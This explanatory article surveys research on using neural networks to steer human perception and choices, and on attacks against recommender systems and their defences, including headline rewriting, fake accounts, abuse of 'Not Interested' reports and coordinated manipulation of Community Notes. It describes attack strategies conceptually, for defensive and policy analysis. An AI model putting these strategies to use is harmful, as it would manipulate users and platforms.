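Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changed people's judgements much more by altering pictures with networks that had undergone adversarial training. This means training a network on adversarial examples so that small changes no longer fool it easily. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest alterations in the main tests, about 90% of answers named the wrong animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations made with an ordinary network had no such targeted effect.

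This is a large effect, and it also suggests that making networks more robust makes them better tools for influencing people. But the alterations weren't tiny. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to a picture, not the change to each pixel, and their limit of 30 is spread over 150,528 values:

30 ÷ √150,528 ≈ 0.077

on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical change of about 20 on the usual scale to 255. That is more than the highest limit, 16, in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments with pairs of pictures. A network that resists small meaningless changes can be fooled only by changes that add something like the features of the target animal, and people respond to those features too. The closer an alteration comes to drawing a dog into the picture, the less it counts as a hidden influence.

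A later study, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), tried to steer individuals. The researchers adjusted their models to each participant using only about 200 of that person's answers, then generated images meant to make two people give different answers. The images resembled handwritten digits and were deliberately ambiguous, so they did not have to overcome a strong first impression.

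### Edits that people can see

The strongest recent result on choices, as opposed to recognition, comes from *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026), which used visible edits to ordinary pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An image generator edited each picture, an AI judge picked the better of two versions and explained why, and a language model turned the explanation into new editing instructions. This cycle ran for 10 to 30 rounds. The edits could change things like lighting and background but had to keep the same object or person.

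The researchers then had people choose between pictures, as a shopper or an employer might. There were 154 participants across two studies. People chose the unedited pictures about 30% of the time and the optimized ones 62% to 68% of the time. (These are averages over comparisons among three versions, so they don't add up to 100%.)

Most of the gain came without repeated optimization. People chose the third version, made with a single request to make the picture more appealing, 56% to 62% of the time. Repeated optimization improved on that significantly with only one of the three methods tested.

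The comparison of the three methods also suggests that much of what made the images appeal to AI models didn't carry over to people. Seven of the nine models tested chose one method's pictures 67% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% for the least successful method. People chose the same two sets 52% and 51% of the time, though the study was too small to detect slight preferences.

Some edits also changed the options themselves, adding plants and better furniture to the hotel rooms and putting the job candidates in business clothes. Preferring a room with better furniture is reasonable, so presentation doesn't explain the whole effect. The nearest political equivalent is a flattering campaign portrait, which can be made without a neural network.

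### Steering choices through rewards

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used neural networks to influence people by controlling the rewards they received or the order of events, without altering any pictures.

In the main experiment, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, when a choice was rewarded. The adversary was a network trained to steer them toward one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often. The researchers first trained one network to imitate the choices of 484 earlier participants, then trained the adversary against it. When they tested the adversary on 157 new people, the participants chose the target 70% of the time.

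The adversary exploited the fact that people saw only the rewards for the square they chose. Suppose it assigns both squares' rewards only when a person is 90% likely to choose the target. On average, the person then collects 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards but only 2.5 of the other square's 25, so the target seems to give rewards nine times as often.

The same method worked in two other tasks. In one, people had to hold back a key press whenever a rare signal appeared. They made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary controlled the timing of the signals, instead of 9.5. In the other, an investment game, an adversary playing the trustee built trust with generous repayments, then kept more of the money. A second adversary, trained to be fair, made the players' earnings more equal.

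Strategies designed for one kind of learner transferred poorly to another. An adversary trained against a simple learning algorithm, rather than on human data, got the simulated humans to choose its target only 58.1% of the time. An attacker would therefore need good data on how people behave in the particular setting.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary controlled every reward in a game where participants had no reason to prefer either square. On a social network, only the platform has that kind of control. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues note that billions of people use systems that control rewards, and propose a way to audit these systems for covert steering. An outsider could perhaps imitate a small part of this by using fake accounts to like a person's posts only when the posts take a certain position, but none of the three experiments resembled that.

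### From a forced choice to an opinion

Veerabadran and colleagues argue that an effect too weak to notice in any one person can still be reliable across a population, and that automation could apply it on a very large scale. This is true, but a reliable effect can be too small to matter, and the laboratory tasks were designed to make small effects visible.

One way to see the problem is a standard model of choice:

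P(choose A) = Φ(v + b)

Here v is how strongly the person already leans towards A, b is the push from the altered picture, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts their sum into a probability. In the experiments with pairs of pictures, v was close to zero because people had no prior view on, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. An average choice rate of 56% then implies a push of 0.15. If the same push acts on somebody who has only a 5% chance of choosing A, the chance rises to 6.8%. The bias therefore shrinks from 6 points to less than 2 when people already have an opinion, as they do about most well-known politicians. An unfamiliar local candidate would be a more promising subject for an attack, as in the experiments on search results.

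Repetition could make up for a weak push, but only if the effect lasts. The smallest alterations, which produced the 52% result, imply a push of 0.05. If every viewing added another 0.05 and none of it faded, 20 viewings would raise 52% to 84%. If the push ends when the picture disappears, the twentieth viewing has no more effect than the first. Participants in the picture experiments answered during or just after each viewing, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts.

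Attention is harder to judge. Elsayed and colleagues' participants sat in a dim room with their eyes on the spot where the picture would appear, and a mask kept them from taking a longer look. People scrolling quickly through a feed also see many pictures briefly, which might help an attacker, but phone users see smaller pictures, usually with a caption, and can stop scrolling to look longer. The platform's compression could also remove some of the pattern.

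The biggest gap in the evidence is whether adversarial images can change how people evaluate things as well as how they recognise them. Veerabadran and colleagues say their results suggest an attack might make a politician's photo look more cat-like, but leave open whether it could make the politician seem more trustworthy. They did not directly test any practical consequences.

Few researchers have studied how adversarial attacks affect people. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. The search must have missed some, since it found none on human perception from 2023, when both Gaziv's and Veerabadran's studies appeared, but even several times as many would be a tiny share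 of the list.

None of the experiments on altered pictures took place in a real feed or asked about a political choice. A field test could show half the participants an altered photo of an unfamiliar candidate and the other half the same photo with the alteration mirrored, then ask both groups days later whom they would support. Detecting a difference of two percentage points would take about 10,000 people in each group, by the formula given earlier for comparing vote shares. That is fewer in total than the 36,906 people in the Facebook advertising experiment.

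## How well can platforms defend themselves?

Platforms can weaken most of these attacks, but no defence in the published tests stops them completely. The better defences roughly halve an attack's effect with little loss of accuracy, at least on stored data. Some defences also rely on user feedback, which gives attackers something new to manipulate.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Rankers often learn from pairs, each made up of an item i that a user clicked and an item j that the user didn't. The loss for one pair is

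−ln σ(s_i − s_j)

where s_i and s_j are the ranking scores and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the clicked item scores 2.0 and the other 1.5, the loss is 0.47. Now suppose that a small change to the embeddings could narrow the gap from 0.5 to 0.2, which would raise the loss to 0.60. Adversarial training looks for the worst such change and trains on that case as well:

minimize over Θ: L(Θ) + λ · max L(Θ + Δ), with Δ no larger than ε

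Θ is the embeddings and other parameters, L is the loss over all pairs, Δ is the worst change, and λ sets how much the attacked case counts. The model learns to keep clicked items further ahead of other items, so an attacker needs a bigger change to reverse the order. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and a later version that alters the features of product photos instead.

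The extra term pulls the model away from the best fit to real clicks, so its recommendations can get worse. This happened in the earlier test on short-video covers and hashtags, where adversarial training also removed less than half of the attack's gain. The training helps mainly against the kinds of change the defender anticipated. The 2020 study of category attacks on fashion recommenders concluded that hardening the image network did not protect them effectively. Descampe and colleagues argue that a majority vote among several models isn't a solution either, because an example that fools one tends to fool the others.

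### Giving every version of a headline the same score

Chen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, apply a similar idea to news. Their defence trains a recommender to score a headline and its rewrites alike:

1. Language models rewrite the training headlines in up to 16 ways, some of them taken from known attacks. A screening step drops rewrites that change names, events, numbers or attributions.
2. Whenever a story comes up in training, the method draws one of its rewrites at random.
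3. The recommender scores both versions for the same reader, and the loss grows with the difference between the scores.

The added loss is

0.3 × ((s_rewrite − s_original) ÷ τ)²

where τ is a fixed scale. If τ is 0.5 and the scores are 2.6 and 2.0, the addition is 0.43, and it disappears when the scores match. All the extra work happens before or during training, so the feed loads as fast as before.

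Chen and colleagues tested PACT on three news recommenders, using the public MIND data. The attacker rewrote 300 headlines, and the researchers measured how each story's rank changed for 50,000 readers in a catalogue of 42,416 stories. In the hardest test, they retrained the attacker against the defended recommender, so it could learn from that recommender's rankings. The table shows the results for LANCE, the attack on news recommenders described earlier.

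| Recommender | Average places gained, no defence | With PACT | Cases in which the story rose, no defence | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAML | 1,444 | 213 | 57.1% | 52.5% |
| NRMS | 2,275 | 1,249 | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| LSTUR | 959 | 47 | 56.6% | 53.2% |

A rewrite with no systematic effect would raise a story in about 50% of cases, so the difference between the last two columns is more significant than it looks. Measured from that baseline, PACT removed at least half of the attack's advantage on all three recommenders. Against the original attacker, which had not trained on the defended recommender, PACT reduced the number of target stories in readers' top 50 by 20% to 29%. Some of those stories would have been there without any attack, so PACT could have reduced the exposure caused by the rewriting by a larger percentage.

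PACT changed accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy by nDCG, which is higher when the stories people clicked are closer to the top of the list. Over the top ten places, it fell by 0.84% for NRMS and 0.30% for NAML and rose by 0.51% for LSTUR. But their test data contained the rewritten headlines, so the comparison doesn't measure how PACT affects accuracy when nobody is attacking.

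The retrained attacker did hardly better against PACT than the original one, which is good evidence that the defence doesn't depend on secrecy. However, the attacker could write only one new version of each headline, whereas a real publisher could test several and keep the best. The defence also assumes that style carries no useful information, although some readers may prefer one style of headline to another. Finally, it depends on screening out rewrites that change a headline's meaning. If a rewrite that turns "accused" into "charged" gets through, the recommender learns to treat the two claims as equivalent.

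### Cleaning and checking pictures

A platform can try to remove adversarial changes from an image before the recommender processes it. Yin and colleagues train one network to reconstruct the clean photo from an altered one. Gradient attacks make many local changes, so the network uses the whole picture to reconstruct each part. A second network learns to distinguish altered pictures from clean ones, so the platform can flag suspicious uploads. Both networks can be added to an existing recommender without retraining it.

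Yin and colleagues report that this defence outperformed earlier ones on two Amazon fashion datasets, against the one-step and many-step gradient attacks explained at the start. The attacks they tested aimed to make recommendations worse in general, so the results are weaker evidence about attempts to promote a chosen item. Success against these two standard attacks also doesn't show how well the defence would work against attackers who knew about it. Because the cleaning network is a neural network, someone with a copy could trace the gradient through it and look for changes that survive the cleaning. If the platform kept the network secret, attackers would have to rely on a surrogate.

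### Finding fake profiles

Detectors of fake accounts assume that fake accounts behave differently from real users. Some learn from labelled examples, and others look for clusters of similar rating histories. One method that Yin and colleagues describe flags users whose ratings are far from the recommender's predictions. The earliest attacks were easy to catch this way because each followed a fixed pattern. According to Wang and colleagues, attackers turned to more adaptable methods once defenders had worked out the patterns.

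Removing accounts also makes recommendations less accurate when the detector flags real users. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 1,000 of them fake, and a detector catches 70% of the fakes but also flags 2% of real users. The platform would remove 700 fake accounts and 1,980 real ones. If the attacker needs only 50 accounts, as in the smallest attacks described earlier, it would remove 35 fake accounts and 1,999 real ones, so about 98% of the removed accounts would be genuine. A detector that flags fewer accounts would spare more real users but miss more fakes. Platforms can limit the harm by giving suspicious accounts less weight instead of deleting them. This also reduces the influence of likes that often remain after an account is deleted.

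### When a safety button becomes the target

Many platforms have a "Not Interested" button. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studied what could happen if a recommender used these reports to guarantee that people see little unwanted content. In this recently proposed design, a model estimates the risk that a user will report each video, and a filter removes every video whose risk is above a cut-off. The system sets the cut-off so that, in past data, the average share of reported videos in people's feeds stays below a target α.

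The weakness is that everyone shares one cut-off. If K of the Q users in the past data are attackers, the guarantee for everyone else becomes

average share of unwanted videos ≤ max(0, α − r·K ÷ (Q + 1))

where r is the average share of their recommendations that the attackers report. In other words, the attackers use up part of the allowance, and the filter must become stricter to compensate. This takes very few people, because real users almost never press the button. On the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, they report about 0.002% of what they see. If 1% of users report a tenth of what they see, they raise the average by 0.1 percentage points, about 50 times as much as everyone else's reports put together.

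In simulations with Kuaishou data, a group of 40 users, or 1% of the total, lowered other users' nDCG by up to 20% while reporting at most 1% of the videos they saw. When the filter removes too much, the system fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched. When attackers reported more, these repeats made up as much as 80% of recommendations.

The strongest strategy was to report the videos with the lowest internal risk scores, since the filter removes those last, but outsiders don't have these scores. When 0.2% of users, about eight people, reported a tenth of the videos they saw, nDCG fell by about 10% if they knew the scores and by about 2% if they reported the most-liked videos instead. Without the scores, attackers who reported less than 1% of the videos they saw had little effect.

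The attackers could not suppress a chosen topic. When they reported every video with a particular tag, that tag lost no more exposure than when they reported the same number of videos at random, because the system only counts how many videos people report. The attack is therefore better suited to disrupting the platform than to censoring one viewpoint. The exception would be a model that already overestimated the risk of one side's videos, because a stricter filter would then remove those first.

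De Toni and colleagues propose giving each user a separate cut-off based only on that user's reports. Against attackers who knew the risk scores, this reduced repeats by about 99% and raised nDCG by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Knowing about the defence wouldn't help attackers, because their reports would affect only their own feeds. But the experiment kept the ranking model fixed. When a platform retrains its model, attackers' behaviour could still influence other users, and the platform can't isolate users during retraining without giving up collaborative filtering.

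### Community Notes

X lets volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. To make manipulation harder, the system, called Community Notes, doesn't simply count votes. It models each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, i_n is how helpful the note is, and f_u and f_n are the political or other leanings of the rater and the note. If only people on one side like a note, the last term explains their ratings and i_n stays low. If people on both sides like it, leanings can't explain the agreement and i_n rises. X publishes a note when i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

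Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down notes they thought were helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published only unhelpful notes. The system has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final result, and it worked well when few raters behaved this way. Above 12%, these raters influenced the result so much that their ratings no longer looked unusual.

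The bad raters in that test did not coordinate, but Truong and colleagues also found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could suppress helpful notes that leaned one way. Meta reported 70,000 contributors to its own version in 2025, and 5% of them would be 3,500 accounts. Even without an attack, the system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in simulations with realistic numbers of ratings per note. On X itself, only 8.3% of the notes submitted up to January 2025 were published. They took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most posts have had most of their audience.

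Attackers may also want to publish a misleading note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports an attack in which a coordinated group fakes agreement between opposing sides. The algorithm learns people's leanings from their ratings, so in principle a group could split up, take opposite sides on other notes, and then agree on the one it wants to promote. The attack targets the core formula, to which X and Meta add safeguards against abuse and coordinated rating. *Gaming Consensus* also estimates how much effort the manipulation takes and uses this to explain why X's safeguards are needed.

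### Does openness help defenders or attackers?

Descampe and colleagues argue that transparency is not enough to make an algorithm accountable. They borrow a method from cryptography, where one counter-example shows that a definition fails. Under one definition, an algorithm is accountable when its rules are public and match what its designers say it does. Their news recommender meets this definition, since it tags stories by topic nearly as well as journalists do. Yet an outsider can send a story to the wrong readers by adding one word, without touching the code. Descampe and colleagues therefore want a stronger standard, under which the algorithm must still do what its designers say it does when somebody tampers with its inputs.

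Transparency and robustness can conflict, because anyone who knows the model's details can craft altered articles more easily. Descampe and colleagues still call transparency an "important ingredient", since nobody can judge whether an algorithm behaves as intended without knowing the intention. They doubt that technical methods can guarantee robustness soon, and suggest that newsrooms use algorithms to help editors decide, with people remaining responsible for the result.

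Auditors reply that secrecy also protects manipulators. After the Dutch election of October 2025, Rathenau Instituut's *Verkiezingsdata onder democratische controle* (2025) told parliament that without the platforms' internal data, researchers, journalists and politicians could hardly establish whether there had been coordinated interference. Truong and colleagues tested X's version of Community Notes, which was possible because X publishes the code. Meta and TikTok use the same core algorithm but give no access to their code.

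Much of the dispute disappears once the two sides specify what a platform should disclose. Attackers gain most from the model's parameters, which let them compute gradients. Auditors of election interference can do much of their work without the parameters, but they need records of which accounts posted what, how many real people saw it, and whether the recommender showed it to them. These records are of little use for altering an image to fool the model. X has done almost the opposite. It published code and ranking weights, but the audit of its code found that it withheld much of what outsiders would need to check its behaviour. Ranking weights are a harder case because they help auditors explain a feed but also help attackers choose which reactions to aim for.

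### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, the main law on these questions, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, assess the risks their services pose to elections and public debate, and take steps to reduce them. Under Article 34(2), the assessment must cover intentional manipulation, including coordinated or automated activity. These platforms must also give researchers access to public data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

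The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), €120 million, went to X in December 2025. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) lists three violations: a misleading blue checkmark, an inaccessible archive of advertisements, and restrictions on researchers' access to data. The Commission calculated that X spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for a checkmark. It also noted that paying subscribers' replies get more visibility, so anyone can buy some reach. None of the violations was a failure to protect the recommender from manipulation. Two investigations that involved X's algorithms were still open when the fine was announced, according to *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown* (Jahangir, 2025).

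*The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026), written for EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, presents the case as proof that outside scrutiny works, because the Commission relied partly on evidence from civil society groups. But the Commission refused to publish its decision, arguing that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. The public could read it only because a US House committee released it.

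The Commission's 2026 findings on recommenders concern users' wellbeing. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February, July and November, and against Meta's Facebook and Instagram in July. Both companies dispute them. The case on the Romanian election is still undecided.

According to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, because pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change the feed, and to stop using viewing time as a signal. This would make it harder for manipulators to gain reach with videos that merely hold people's attention, but false "not interested" reports would become more useful to them if TikTok used those reports to rank videos for other people. De Toni and colleagues' results suggest that TikTok could avoid this by applying each person's reports only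 to that person's feed.

### The Dutch assessment

*Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, Van Eeden et al., 2026) is the broadest assessment of these measures. The Rathenau Instituut, which advises the Dutch parliament on technology, produced it at parliament's request. The report examines how foreign states could exploit recommenders during elections, using published research, court records, written answers from platforms and consultations with experts. It concludes that existing laws and platform rules are "only partially effective". Experts told the researchers that platforms don't seem to take even simple steps such as removing fake accounts, but removal rates in the NATO centre's test varied too widely between platforms for this to be true of all of them.

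Ex and colleagues did not measure the effect of interference on election results, and they say the lack of data makes it difficult to assess whether the platforms' measures work. Their conclusion is therefore a well-informed judgement, and better data could show that the measures are more or less effective than they concluded.

They recommend changing the design of platforms, giving regulators and researchers more data, and making society more resilient, for instance through independent journalism and stronger election procedures. In a separate paper for parliament, Rathenau Instituut (2026) argues that changing how recommenders work would be more effective than the ban in the Dutch coalition agreement, which could conflict with freedom of expression. Gemeente.nu summarises one suggested change as rewarding content that connects people instead of content that divides them. Community Notes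 already applies a version of this principle, and the attacks on it show that a recommender built this way would need protection against people who fake agreement.
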